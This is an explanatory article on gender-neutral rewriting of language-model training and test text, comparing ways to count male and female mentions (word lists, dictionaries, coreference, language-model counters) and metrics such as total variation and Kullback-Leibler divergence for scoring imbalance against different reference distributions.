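# Gender-neutral rewriting of training and evaluation text, and how its effect on male and female mentions is measured

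## Gendered words in text and what neutral rewriting replaces

Gender-neutral rewriting replaces words that mark a person as male or female with words that do not, such as "he" with "they" or "fireman" with "firefighter". Authors and editors have done this by hand since the 1970s. Researchers now use programs to do it to training text, from which language models learn, and to evaluation text, the prompts, questions, captions or sentences used to test them. They do this partly because such text tends to mention men more often than women. In *They, Them, Theirs*, Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021) took 100 million sentences from Wikipedia and kept the 15 million whose gendered pronouns were all of one gender. In about 70% of those, the pronouns were masculine.

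### Where English marks gender

Most English nouns for people, such as "neighbour" or "student", fit anyone. Gender shows up in a handful of places.

| Kind of word | Male | Female | Possible neutral substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | he, him, his, himself | she, her, hers, herself | they, them, their, theirs, themselves |
| Kinship words | father, brother, son | mother, sister, daughter | parent, sibling, child |
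| Job titles and roles | policeman, chairman | policewoman, actress | police officer, chair, actor |
| Titles of address | Mr | Mrs, Miss, Ms | Mx, or no title |
| First names | David | Rebekah | an initial |

Words that mark a person in this way are gendered terms, and each occurrence of a word or name that refers to a person or a group of people is a mention. *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (2022) points out that English seldom marks gender in the form of a noun, though the endings "-man" and "-ess" are exceptions. The spelling of "aunt", for example, does not show that the word is gendered. A program that replaces or counts gendered terms therefore needs a word list or a model that has learned which words are gendered.

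The rows of the table also differ in how firmly they tie a word to a real person. Cao and Daumé III (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, distinguish lexical gender, which is part of a word's meaning ("mother", "Mrs."), from referential gender, which a text gives to a particular person, in English mostly through pronouns. "Son" is lexically male even in a sentence about sons in general. "Policeman" gives referential gender when the writer means a certain man, but not when the sentence is about what every policeman should do. Social gender is their term for what people merely expect. On hearing that someone's cousin is a librarian, many listeners infer a woman, though neither word marks gender. A word list can cover lexical gender fairly well, but social cues can appear anywhere in a text, and Cao and Daumé III judged that removing them was impossible.

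Rewriters commonly replace "actress" with "actor" and "heroine" with "hero", on the view that the shorter form now covers everyone. Cao and Daumé III note that "actor" can still suggest a man, and in some varieties of English may refer only to men. The replacement therefore removes a female mention and may add a male one, depending on how the counter (the word list, program or model that classifies words as male, female or neutral mentions) classifies the new word.

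### Languages with grammatical gender

English is an easy case for neutral rewriting. Sczesny, Formanowicz and Moser (2016), in *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?*, sort languages into three types. In genderless languages such as Turkish and Finnish, neither nouns nor pronouns routinely signal gender. Turkish "o", for example, means both "he" and "she", though these languages do have words for "father" and "woman", and some Finnish job titles end in "-mies", "man". Natural gender languages such as English and Swedish mark gender on pronouns and a minority of nouns. In grammatical gender languages such as German and French, every noun has a gender, even if it names an object, and other words in the sentence agree with it. In the German for "a clever female student", "eine kluge Studentin", all three words are marked feminine.

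The usual remedy depends on the language. For English, reformers have mostly recommended neutralisation, such as replacing "policeman" with "police officer". For German, they have recommended feminisation, or naming women alongside men ("Elektrikerinnen und Elektriker" for electricians), usually mixed with neutral forms to keep sentences manageable. Feminisation adds female words to a count of mentions, whereas neutralisation removes gendered words from it. Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov (2021), in *NeuTral Rewriter*, describe a program that neutralises English sentences. They think a similar method could work in other languages, but note that few have settled on neutral pronouns and word endings.

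### Masculine generics and singular "they"

A masculine generic is a masculine word used for people of any or unknown gender, such as "mankind", "the user … he", or German "Lehrer" for a mixed staff of teachers. Feminine words refer to women only. In Britain, an act of 1850 made the convention law by providing that masculine words in statutes should include females. But Sczesny and colleagues review experiments in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Spanish in which masculine generics made people think of men more than of women. In one German study, respondents named fewer female politicians as possible chancellors when the question used only "Kanzler" than when it used "Kanzler oder Kanzlerin".

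Generic words such as "mankind" complicate counts of male and female mentions because they are male words that do not refer to a particular man. They also explain only part of the surplus of male words. The same review cites an analysis of 800,000 Reuters news messages from 1996 and 1997 in which "he" was more frequent than "she", and most uses of "he" presumably referred to actual men. Another study it cites, of about 1.2 million American books from 1900 to 2008, found a higher proportion of female pronouns in periods when women's status was higher, as measured by education, employment and other indicators.

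The standard English replacement for generic "he" is singular "they", as in "somebody left their umbrella". It dates from the fourteenth century, and grammarians have objected to it since the eighteenth. It takes a plural verb even for one person, so a rewrite must change verbs as well as pronouns. Its acceptance in formal writing is recent. The American Psychological Association (APA) endorsed it in October 2019, according to WHYY's *Merriam-Webster declares ‘they’ its 2019 word of the year*. Two years later, according to Indiana University Libraries' *Style Guide for Gender-Inclusive Writing*, the APA's was still the only one of three major American style guides to endorse it fully for a person of unknown gender. The *Chicago Manual of Style* followed in 2024.

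Renström (2025), in *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns*, distinguishes two current uses of "they". Generic "they" refers to anyone, regardless of gender, and makes gender less noticeable. Nonbinary "they" refers to a person who identifies as neither a woman nor a man, and makes the existence of other genders more noticeable. Only the context shows which one a writer means. Automatic rewriting adds a third use, "they" for a person whom the original text called "he" or "she", and readers of the rewritten text cannot reliably tell it from the other two.

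### Counts and stereotypes

People who object to the way a text treats men and women may have either of two things in mind. Compare these sentences:

> He is a nurse, and so are his father and his brother.

> He is an engineer and she is a nurse.

The first example has five male mentions and no female ones, and if anything it goes against the stereotype of nursing. It shows representation imbalance, a difference in how often a text mentions each group, regardless of what it says about them. The second example has one male and one female pronoun, but the jobs follow the stereotype. This is a stereotyped association, a tendency to link a group with particular roles or traits, and it can persist when mentions are equal.

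*Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) treats representation and association as separate measures of model-generated text. The representation score rises as the groups' shares of mentions move away from an even split. The association score rises as the groups differ more in how often they appear with stereotyped terms such as occupations. In *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) trained word representations on neutralised text and found less gender stereotyping on most of their tests. This is evidence about association, but not about how often the text mentioned men and women.

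### Neutralising, swapping and balancing

Neutral rewriting has two main alternatives. Gender swapping replaces male terms with female ones and the reverse ("he" with "she", "father" with "mother"), either in place or in an extra copy of the text. Balancing leaves the existing text alone and adds text about the under-mentioned group, for instance more biographies of women. (Renström and others who write on language reform use "balancing" for something else, namely paired forms such as "he or she".)

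One argument for neutralising is that the other two methods leave out nonbinary people. Vanmassenhove and colleagues observe that earlier rewriting methods produced only male and female alternatives, and Renström criticises "he or she" for the same reason. But neutralising deletes mentions of women along with mentions of men, in text that usually had fewer mentions of women to begin with. Researchers also combine the methods. Sun and colleagues added gender-swapped sentences to their neutral rewriter's training data to offset the masculine majority in Wikipedia.

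### From style guides to training text

The idea comes from feminist linguistics, which by the 1970s treated masculine generics as a form of exclusion. Guidelines for psychologists, teachers and publishers appeared in that decade, and Casey Miller and Kate Swift's *The Handbook of Nonsexist Writing* followed in 1980. In 1987 Canada and the Nordic countries pressed UNESCO to adopt gender-fair language, and both UNESCO and the European Union later issued guidelines. Opponents called the new forms ugly or an imposition on free expression. Renström thinks the politicisation of the subject is still a significant barrier.

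Rules requiring gender-fair language seem to work when they are enforced. Sczesny and colleagues cite a study of APA journal articles from 1965 to 2004 that found no generic "he" from 1985 onward. Authors had to comply to be published. Austria fines companies whose job advertisements fail to address both genders. Masculine generics appear in 9% of advertisements there, compared with 27% in German-speaking Switzerland.

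Style guides apply only to new text, but language models learn from existing text, much of it by writers who followed no such guide. Programs can rewrite that text. Vanmassenhove and colleagues followed the European Parliament's guidelines in deciding which nouns their program should replace. More recently, *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) cites a shared task, a contest on common data, in generating gender-inclusive language in several languages. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that requests forty feminine, forty masculine and forty neutral sentences for each set of job words, such as "ad-woman", "ad-man" and "ad-person".

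Bartl and Leavy give the main argument for changing training text. Models learn outdated ideas about gender from it and pass them on to applications such as hiring systems, so the language should be fair from the outset. They list three aims of gender-inclusive language: to avoid masculine generics, to drop irrelevant distinctions ("headmistress" and "headmaster" become "headteacher"), and to include people who are neither men nor women. A writer can follow all three and still call a particular woman "she", but the program Bartl and Leavy used replaces every "he" and "she", whoever the pronoun refers to. They count the resulting loss of those two words from the model's vocabulary as a limitation, and suggest that later work might rewrite only the generic cases, or only a percentage of pronouns.

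With evaluation text, the concern is more what a test measures. A gendered word in a test item is a clue that whoever answers may rely on. To learn which clues people rely on, Cao and Daumé III had them decide whom a pronoun referred to in passages with one kind of clue removed at a time. The balance of masculine and feminine sentences also matters. Sun and colleagues included equal numbers of each in their test set so that a rewriter could not score well by handling only one.

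### One paragraph, before and after

Here is an invented paragraph with most kinds of marking in it:

> Mrs. Alvarez is the chairwoman of the harbour board. Her brother David was a fireman until he hurt his back, and now he runs the ferry office. She says every captain must know his own boat, and that the sea was here before mankind.

A rewrite that covers pronouns, job titles and generic "man", the main targets of Vanmassenhove and colleagues' program, gives this:

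> Mrs. Alvarez is the chairperson of the harbour board. Their brother David was a firefighter until they hurt their back, and now they run the ferry office. They say every captain must know their own boat, and that the sea was here before humankind.

Reformers would consider two of the changes pure improvements, since "his own boat" and "mankind" were masculine generics. The verbs "runs" and "says" also had to change. It is no longer clear whose back was bad, or whether the remark about captains comes from Mrs. Alvarez, David or both. Sun and colleagues excluded sentences with more than one person from their task to avoid this kind of ambiguity.

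The rewrite still contains "Mrs.", "brother" and "David". The original had four female words ("Mrs.", "chairwoman", "her", "she") and eight male ones, counting the name and the two generics. The rewrite has one female word and two male ones, so nine of the twelve gendered words are gone, but the female share is still one third.

Cao and Daumé III also deleted titles of address from the test passages they neutralised, changed words like "sister" to "sibling", and replaced each name with a random initial and surname. In their printed example, Lyndon B. Johnson becomes "T. Schneider" but is still described as the 36th President of the United States. This does no harm in a test of whom a pronoun refers to, but a model trained on such text would learn false history.

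## Counting male and female mentions

A reader can count the twelve gendered words in the paragraph about Mrs. Alvarez in under a minute, but training corpora run to billions of words, so researchers use programs to count. Different programs count different words, so two of them can give different results for which gender a text mentions more, even when both work as designed.

### Short word lists

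The simplest counter splits a text into words and adds one to the male or female total for each word that matches a list of male or female words. One such pair of lists comes from BOLD, a 2021 set of English prompts for testing social bias in the text that models write. The male list is "he, him, his, himself, man, men, he's, boy, boys", and the female list is "she, her, hers, herself, woman, women, she's, girl, girls". The lists were meant for model output, but *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) also applies them to corpora.

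The program has to match whole words, because "he" also occurs inside "the" and "man" inside "woman". But whole-word matching misses any form that isn't on the list. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), for example, searched model responses for 17 male and 18 female terms, including "brother" but not "brothers". Unlike BOLD's lists, its list includes kinship words and "sir" but omits "boy" and "girl". According to the paper, a match may refer to a client, a relative or someone in a quotation, and a response without any match is not necessarily gender-neutral.

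Short word lists err mostly by missing mentions. BOLD's lists match nothing in "Mr. Hale thanked the actress" or in any sentence that refers to people only by name. They can also overcount, since every generic "man" or "he" adds a male mention.

### Person nouns in 55 languages

Lists of pronouns don't work for genderless languages such as Turkish and Finnish. *The GENDER-GAP Pipeline* (Muller, Alastruey and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts kinship words and other nouns for people in 55 languages. Its word lists started with about ten common English nouns in each of three classes: masculine ("man", "father"), feminine ("woman", "mother") and unspecified ("person", "parent"). Native speakers translated the nouns, added synonyms and inflected forms, and changed the class where necessary. Spanish "abuelos", for example, can mean grandfathers or grandparents, so it belongs to both the masculine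 and the unspecified class. The program counts the matches in each class, so "My mother was a nurse" adds one to the feminine total. It then divides each total by the number of words in the whole text.

Muller and colleagues ran the counter on two sets of sentences for testing translation systems, FLORES (from Wikipedia) and NTREX (from news), and on 100,000 documents per language from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all words. The last is the percentage of samples (sentences or web documents) that contain at least one listed noun.

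| Text | Feminine | Masculine | Unspecified | Samples with a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES, English | 0.121 | 0.065 | 0.379 | 11.2 |
| FLORES, average of languages | 0.128 | 0.144 | 0.302 | 10.1 |
| NTREX, English | 0.166 | 0.203 | 0.379 | 15.5 |
| NTREX, average of languages | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.329 | 13.4 |
| Common Crawl, English | 0.120 | 0.115 | 0.243 | 9.4 |
| Common Crawl, average of languages | 0.212 | 0.260 | 0.251 | 12.0 |

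On average across languages, masculine nouns outnumber feminine nouns in NTREX, FLORES and Common Crawl. In NTREX, masculine nouns lead by more than the margin of error in 30 of 45 languages. In English, however, feminine nouns are more common in FLORES, and the counts are close to even in Common Crawl.

These results are based on few words. The English FLORES sentences contain 23,211 words, so the percentages correspond to 28 feminine nouns and 15 masculine ones. Only about a tenth of samples contain a listed noun. The count ignores the rest, including every sentence whose only mention of a person is "he" or "the minister". Muller and colleagues reasonably consider a tenth a lot for such a short list, but the list consists largely of family words. If writers are more likely to describe women as wives and mothers than men as husbands and fathers, the count will understate the surplus of male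 mentions.

Translating the list introduces errors. In Vietnamese, up to 45.7% of samples match, partly because "ba" means both "father" and "three", so "three years ago" counts as a male mention. In Korean, at most 2.5% match. The list also misses many word forms in languages such as Zulu and Uzbek, which build long words out of many parts.

Some differences in the counts between languages reflect real differences in the text. An English headline about a shark that injured a 13-year-old has no listed noun, but the Spanish translator wrote "niño" ("boy"). Lithuanian has no single word for siblings and uses "brothers and sisters". Muller and colleagues therefore warn against comparing figures across languages. The counts also depend on the kind of text, with Lithuanian leaning masculine in NTREX and feminine in Common Crawl.

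### Documents that contain a pronoun

*ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023) counts documents instead of words. Its program marks a document as female if it contains "she", "her", "hers" or "herself", as male if it contains "he", "him", "his" or "himself", and as both if it contains words from each list. The program was run on four English collections that developers commonly use to train language models.

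| Collection | Documents | With a female pronoun | With a male pronoun | Male to female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 642 million | 26.6% | 47.9% | 1.80 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 16.6 million | 23.6% | 52.5% | 2.22 |
| Wikipedia | 5.9 million | 14.4% | 39.5% | 2.75 |
| HackerNews | 0.8 million | 7.2% | 27.3% | 3.78 |

Male pronouns are more common than female ones in every corpus. In Common Crawl they appear in 1.8 times as many documents, although the noun counter found nearly equal numbers of male and female nouns in English Common Crawl. The two teams used different samples and units, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the choice of words to count probably explains much of the gap. "He" can refer to any man, whether a footballer or a finance minister, whereas "husband" refers only to a married man. The pattern is the same in Wikipedia, where male pronouns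 are well ahead but the FLORES sentences contain more feminine nouns than masculine ones.

The imbalance is again reversed for the adjectives. Esiobu and colleagues found "female" in 3.51% of documents and "male" in 2.72%, averaged over the four collections. "Male" was more common only in HackerNews. They attribute the greater frequency of "female" to writers treating men as the default and using "female" to mark an exception, as in "a female engineer". If so, a high count of "female" may mean that a text mentions few women, and adding these adjectives to a list of pronouns will make the imbalance look smaller.

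Counting the documents that mention each gender is fast, and one long biography cannot dominate the result. But a document with one "she" and 200 "he"s counts once for each gender. Long documents are likely to contain both, so the male-to-female ratio tends toward one as documents get longer, whatever the balance inside them. The method is also poor for checking a rewrite, because a program could replace 199 of the 200 "he"s and the document would still count once for male.

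### Dictionary definitions and name lists

Longer lists reduce omissions, but somebody has to judge every word and keep the list up to date. Bartl and Leavy (2022) report in *Inferring Gender* that the lists in earlier research ranged from two words to about 120. They propose using dictionaries instead. Their program takes the first four definitions of a noun in each of three dictionaries and searches the first twenty words of each definition for five pairs of plainly gendered words, such as "woman" and "man". A nun is "a woman belonging to a religious order", so "nun" is labelled feminine. If masculine and feminine words are equally frequent, or absent, the noun is labelled neutral. The program then combines the labels from the three dictionaries by vote.

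Using dictionary definitions to determine a noun's gender goes wrong when the dictionary is old-fashioned. One dictionary defines a businessman as "a person engaged in commercial or industrial business", which would make the word neutral. Bartl and Leavy added a rule that nouns ending in "-man" or "-boy" are masculine, with exceptions for words like "human". They also object to an older technique that guesses a noun's gender from nearby pronouns. Because most nurses are women, that technique may label "nurse" as female. It would then count more female mentions wherever a text discusses nursing, even if all the nurses in it were men.

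Dictionaries are little help with names, which need separate lists. *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text* (2025) combines such lists with pronouns to measure whether men or women perform an action more often. When the program finds a phrase such as "solve the problem", it searches the preceding text for the nearest pronoun or name and assigns the action to that person's gender. "Jack tried to solve the problem" therefore counts as male. This method works for simple sentences, but in "The man who married Anna became a nurse" the nearest name is Anna, so the program would count the nurse as female. Names can also be ambiguous, as with Andrea, which is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany.

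Even with a perfect word list, counting male and female mentions doesn't capture their order. *Gender Inequality in English Textbooks Around the World* (2025) counts male and female words but also records which gender comes first in phrases such as "boys and girls". Such a phrase adds one to each total, so the totals alone would show no imbalance.

### Coreference resolution

Coreference resolution identifies which words in a text refer to the same person. It lets a program count "the captain" as a male mention because a later "he" refers to the captain. *From Gentlemen to Frontiermen* (2026) used it to select male-centred passages from English-language fiction of 1771 to 1930. The software inferred each character's gender and counted the male and female mentions in 35,434 passages. Male mentions outnumbered female ones in 22,197 passages (63%), and the reverse was true in 12,831. The other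 406 were tied or had fewer than two gendered mentions.

Because coreference software performs poorly on archaic prose, the study also counted pronouns alone in the male-dominated passages. In every period, between 75% and 77% of them were male. This is good evidence that the passages as a group are about men, but it does not show how often the software assigned an individual mention to the wrong person.

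*Fair Play in the Newsroom* (2025) counts mentions in news articles in a similar way, grouping them by person and reporting names and pronouns separately. In 10,019 texts from 2023, women received 38.5% of mentions by name and a similar share, 39.5%, of mentions by pronoun. The paper also appears to count the people mentioned, giving 6,892 women and 9,194 men. If so, women were 43% of the people but received 39% of all mentions, because the articles mentioned each man about 6.1 times on average and each woman about 5.2 times. A publication could therefore write about equal numbers of men and women and still mention men more.

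### One paragraph, three counts

This invented paragraph contains no "she" or "her":

> Ruth Okafor ran the island clinic for thirty years. Patients trusted Ruth, though the doctor could be blunt. When the ferry captain broke his wrist, he asked for a specialist from the mainland. Dr. Okafor set the bone anyway. His wife and his mother sent flowers.

BOLD's lists match four male words ("his" three times and "he" once) and no female ones. The noun counter counts two female words, "wife" and "mother", and no male ones. A careful reader who resolves every reference and takes Ruth to be a woman's name counts five male mentions (the captain and the four pronouns) and six female ones (the wife, the mother and the four references to the doctor). The patients and the specialist are not marked as male or female.

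So one paragraph is entirely male, entirely female or nearly balanced, depending on the counting method. The full count describes the paragraph best, but it is also the most easily distorted by errors. Dr. Ruth Okafor is the last person named before "His wife", so a program might link the pronouns in "His wife and his mother" to her and use them to determine her gender. All four references to her would then count as male, and the result would change from five male and six female mentions to nine male and two female. Word lists avoid this error because they don't link words to each other. Coreference systems can also have gender biases, and Esiobu and colleagues list three datasets that other researchers built to measure them.

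### Language models as counters

Spanish has grammatical gender, so most gendered nouns in a text, such as the feminine "la mesa" ("the table"), do not refer to people. Derner and colleagues use a language model to pick out the ones that do. They give it one sentence at a time, with a prompt to list every noun and pronoun and label each as masculine or feminine and as referring to a person or not. The prompt excludes surnames and includes five sentences that the researchers analysed by hand. For "La enfermera va al hospital" ("The nurse goes to the hospital"), the correct answer is that "enfermera" is a feminine word for a person and "hospital" is a masculine word for a thing. The program then counts the masculine and feminine words for people, ignoring adjectives because they only repeat the gender of a noun.

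Derner and colleagues applied this method to Spanish text and applied BOLD's lists to the English versions of the same sentences. They drew two samples of 1,000 sentence pairs from each of four collections. The table gives the number of male mentions per female mention in each sample.

| Collection | English, BOLD's lists | Spanish, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Europarl (European Parliament debates) | 1.39 and 1.46 | 3.98 and 3.94 |
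| CCAligned (web pages) | 1.07 and 1.07 | 4.03 and 4.54 |
| Global Voices (news and stories) | 1.43 and 1.43 | 4.48 and 4.39 |
| WMT-News (news) | 3.08 and 3.44 | 6.04 and 5.22 |

Derner and colleagues present the English figures only as background, and warn against concluding that the Spanish versions are several times as male as the English ones. The two methods count very different things. In the Europarl samples, BOLD's lists matched 119 English words, while the language model found 1,413 Spanish words for people. "The president" is not counted in English, but "el presidente" is counted as a male mention. Spanish also often leaves out subject pronouns, which account for many of the English matches.

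Masculine generics widen the difference. "Los profesores" may be a mixed group of teachers, but the method counts it as male. One of the hand-analysed examples in the prompt likewise labels "estudiantes" ("students") as masculine. Derner and colleagues defend this by arguing that current guidelines favour naming both genders ("profesores y profesoras"), so using the masculine plural alone is itself a form of under-representation. That is reasonable, but the Spanish ratio then combines how often the text is about men with how often it uses a masculine word for everyone. Measuring only how often the text is about men would require a different counting method.

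Counts can also be wrong in the opposite direction, because some Spanish nouns have a fixed gender regardless of the person. "Persona" is feminine even for a man, and "miembro" ("member") is usually masculine even for a woman. Derner and colleagues note that such nouns make up only 5.8% of the words for people, but 258 of them count as female and 92 as male. The Spanish samples contain just 1,078 apparent female mentions, so almost a quarter of these are words like "persona" that don't indicate the person's gender. Excluding all the fixed-gender nouns raises the overall ratio from 4.6 to 5.9 male mentions per female one.

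The same method gave ratios between 2.0 and 2.9 for official documents in Valencian, a language closely related to Spanish. Derner and colleagues suggest that official writing may follow more inclusive conventions. *Gender Representation Bias Analysis in LLM-Generated Czech and Slovenian Texts* (Derner and Batistič, 2025) later extended the method to stories written by language models. The balance between male and female references varied considerably across models, and some produced nearly equal numbers of each.

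### Checking a counter against human labels

To validate a counter, researchers label a sample by hand and compare the program's labels with their own. The standard measures are precision, the share of the program's answers that are correct, and recall, the share of the hand-labelled words that the program finds and labels correctly. Derner and colleagues tested five language models on 100 Spanish sentences from Europarl, running each model five times. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, had a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 91.0%. For Valencian, both were about 84%. The open model Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion parameters, had a precision of 75% and a recall of 80% in Spanish.

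The reported recall is slightly too high because the formula leaves out words that the model found but mislabelled. The figure reported as accuracy, 89.4%, includes those words and is what most researchers would call recall. A bigger problem is that the scores cover all nouns and pronouns, and only about a tenth of these refer to people in the Europarl samples. A model could do very well on words for things, such as "table" and "hospital", and noticeably worse on words for people, without much effect on the total score.

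Bartl and Leavy report that their dictionary method correctly labelled 84% of 515 nouns from Wikipedia articles and 87% of a list of 134 nouns, most of them gendered. For comparison, a program that labelled every noun neutral would have scored 60% on the Wikipedia nouns, because 310 of the 515 were neutral.

When measuring imbalance, errors matter most if they affect one gender more than the other. In a text with 100 male and 100 female mentions, a counter that misses ten of each still gives a male share of half. One that finds 95 of the male mentions and 85 of the female ones also has 90% recall overall, but gives a male share of 53%. A single accuracy score cannot distinguish these counters, so a validation should give precision and recall separately for male and female mentions.

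## Turning counts into a measure of imbalance

Suppose a corpus of one million words contains 3,000 male mentions, 1,000 female mentions and 4,000 neutral ones, such as "the doctor" or "they". Researchers reduce such counts to one number in several ways, and for this corpus the results range from 0.07 to 2,000. The measures differ in more than scale, since a change to the text can lower one without affecting another. In the formulas below, m and f are the numbers of male and female mentions, and w is the number of words in the corpus.

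### Ratio, share and gap

| Measure | Formula | Invented corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Male-to-female ratio | m ÷ f | 3.0 |
| Female share | f ÷ (m + f) | 25% |
| Gap per million words | 1,000,000 × (m − f) ÷ w | 2,000 |

The ratio and the share carry the same information, and neither shows how many mentions it is based on. A text with three male mentions and one female mention has a ratio of 3, but one more "she" would halve it to 1.5. Confidence intervals make this uncertainty visible.

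The ratio is also asymmetric, since it ranges from 0 to 1 when female mentions are more common and from 1 to infinity when male mentions are. If one corpus has a ratio of 3 and another of the same size has a ratio of 1/3, the average is 1.67, which wrongly suggests that male mentions are more common overall. Taking logarithms fixes this, because ln 3 is 1.10 and ln(1/3) is −1.10, so the average is 0.

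*Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* describes a measure of this kind for models. It takes the probability that a model continues "The [occupation] was a" with a female word, divides it by the probability of a male word, and averages the logarithm of this ratio over many occupations. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the average was 0.905, a lean towards female words. With "incompetent" added before the occupation it was 0.014, described in the survey as fair. That may be too generous, since strongly male and strongly female occupations can cancel out and also give an average near zero.

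The gap per million words reflects how much gendered language a text contains. The noun counts for 55 languages can be converted to it directly. In the English FLORES sentences, feminine nouns outnumber masculine ones by 560 per million words. But a gap of 2,000 could mean 3,000 mentions of one gender and 1,000 of the other, or 102,000 and 100,000, which is close to balance. The gap also shrinks if somebody adds text that mentions nobody, or if a program removes male and female words at the same rate.

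### Total variation distance

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), tested 30 language models and scored the text they wrote for "demographic representation". The calculation has three steps. Count every word on each group's list across all the texts, divide each count by the total so that the shares add up to 1, and compare the shares with a reference distribution, the shares taken as the standard. The comparison uses total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences:

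> TVD = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the observed share of group i and qᵢ is its reference share. HELM uses equal shares as its reference, though its formula allows others. For the invented corpus, the distance is ½ × (|0.75 − 0.5| + |0.25 − 0.5|) = 0.25. This means a quarter of the 4,000 gendered mentions would have to change from male to female to match the reference.

The distance can make an imbalance look small. In one test in *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained*, the model Llama 2 produced 3,257 male words and 2,464 female ones. The distance is about 0.07, which the survey describes as a slight bias, but the model produced 32% more male words than female ones. With equal shares as the reference, the maximum distance for k groups is (k − 1)/k rather than 1, so it is 0.5 for two groups and 0.67 for three.

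Total variation distance doesn't show which group is mentioned more. HELM's version pools the counts across texts, so it also doesn't show how mentions are spread among them. A hundred stories about men and a hundred equally long stories about women would together score zero, meaning no imbalance.

Errors in the word lists also affect the measure. HELM has 20 words for each gender, and the printed female list has "femen" where the male list has "males", so "females" would not count. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025), a Python package that includes HELM's measure, demonstrates it on four sample sentences. Its short word lists match two male and two female words, so the distance from equal shares is zero. But the sentences also contain "mother" and "aunt", which are not on the female list. Adding them raises the female count to four and the distance to 0.17.

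### Kullback-Leibler divergence

Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the same two sets of shares through logarithms:

> KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

It is zero when the shares match and positive otherwise. *Constructing Holistic Measures for Social Biases in Masked Language Models* (2023) notes that it is asymmetric, so swapping p and q changes the result. *KG-FairDiff* (2026), on image generation, puts the observed shares first and compares them with equal shares. The invented corpus scores 0.131 in that order. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) puts the desired shares first and halves the sum. The corpus scores 0.144 before halving and 0.072 after. A published figure is therefore hard to interpret without the exact formula, including the base of the logarithm.

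The order matters most when a group is missing. If the corpus had no female mentions, the divergence would be 0.69 with the observed shares first and infinite with the reference first.

Kullback-Leibler divergence also makes improvements look larger. If the female share rose from 25% to 37.5%, total variation distance from equal shares would halve, from 0.25 to 0.125, while the divergence (observed shares first) would fall by about three quarters, from 0.131 to 0.032. A percentage reduction in "imbalance" therefore depends heavily on the measure used.

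### The representation ratio

The representation ratio is a group's observed share divided by its share in a comparison population, p ÷ q. A value of 1 means the two shares match. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, collected 500,000 short texts from five language models. For the half whose prompts set up no power difference between characters, they compared the characters' gender shares with those in the US Census. The median ratio was 1.07 for feminine characters and 0.10 for non-binary ones. For the invented corpus, compared with equal shares, the ratio is 0.5 for women and 1.5 for men.

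Unlike the two distances, this measure shows which groups are underrepresented, and it makes the near-absence of a small group easy to see. If a group makes up 1% of the population and 0.1% of the mentions, its ratio is 0.1, but its shortfall adds less than 0.01 to the total variation distance. However, the ratio does not reflect the size of the group. A few more mentions can double it for a very small group but would barely change it for women or men.

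### Choosing the reference distribution

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked six language models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Whether that is too many, and by how much, depends on the reference. Women are 33.0% of current US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents. Here is the invented corpus scored against the same three references, supposing that it is about American chief executives:

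| Reference | Female share in reference | Total variation distance | Representation ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50.0% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| US residents | 49.8% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| US chief executives | 33.0% | 0.08 | 0.76 |

A target of equal shares needs no data and is easy to explain. Under HELM's rule, a model has no bias of this kind if it mentions the groups at equal rates. Zheng and colleagues object that this gives equal weight to categories rather than to people, so each member of a small category gets more weight than each member of a large one. The result also depends on how the categories are drawn, because splitting one category in two raises its members' total target share even though the population is unchanged.

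Population shares avoid this. If every resident counts equally, each category is due its share of residents, however finely the categories are divided. Zheng and colleagues use this reference for their own benchmark because they argue that a prompt naming a country is about that country's public, and that leaving some of its members out of a role needs a justification. They acknowledge that other publics are possible, such as citizens, the intended audience or the speakers of a language. Choosing a public is harder for training text, which is often not tied to a single country.

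Using official figures as the reference still requires choosing a month and a definition of the population. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) tests how much these choices affect the measured distance by comparing a set of synthetic Korean personas with 19 monthly editions of the resident register, and with census figures for the total population and for Korean nationals only.

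The third option is the actual shares of men and women in the subject being written about. Using them makes it possible to distinguish text that reflects an existing imbalance from text that exaggerates it. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compares the people that models invent for 41 occupations with US labour statistics. Zheng and colleagues reply that today's workforce is partly a product of discrimination and unequal access to training, so accurate statistics about it do not show that invented characters ought to match it. They accept the workforce as a standard only when someone has stated and defended a purpose that calls for it, such as simulating a labour market or reconstructing history.

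Their argument is convincing for invented characters, because an invented character's gender can't be inaccurate. It is weaker for much training text. A history of the British cabinet in 1900 mentions men because the ministers were men, and comparing it with a 50% reference would penalise it for being accurate. But subject matter is itself partly a choice, since an encyclopaedia's editors decide whom to write about. Equal or population shares are suitable references for measuring how visible women are in a corpus, while subject-matter shares are suitable for judging whether the corpus describes its subject faithfully.

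The choice between equal and population shares hardly matters for men and women, because the female share ranges only from 48.4% in India to 51.4% in South Africa across the 12 countries and regions that Zheng and colleagues studied. The choice matters much more for race, religion and sexual orientation. For these attributes, they used Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of Kullback-Leibler divergence that ranges from 0 to 1. Switching from population to equal shares changed individual scores by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, depending on the model.

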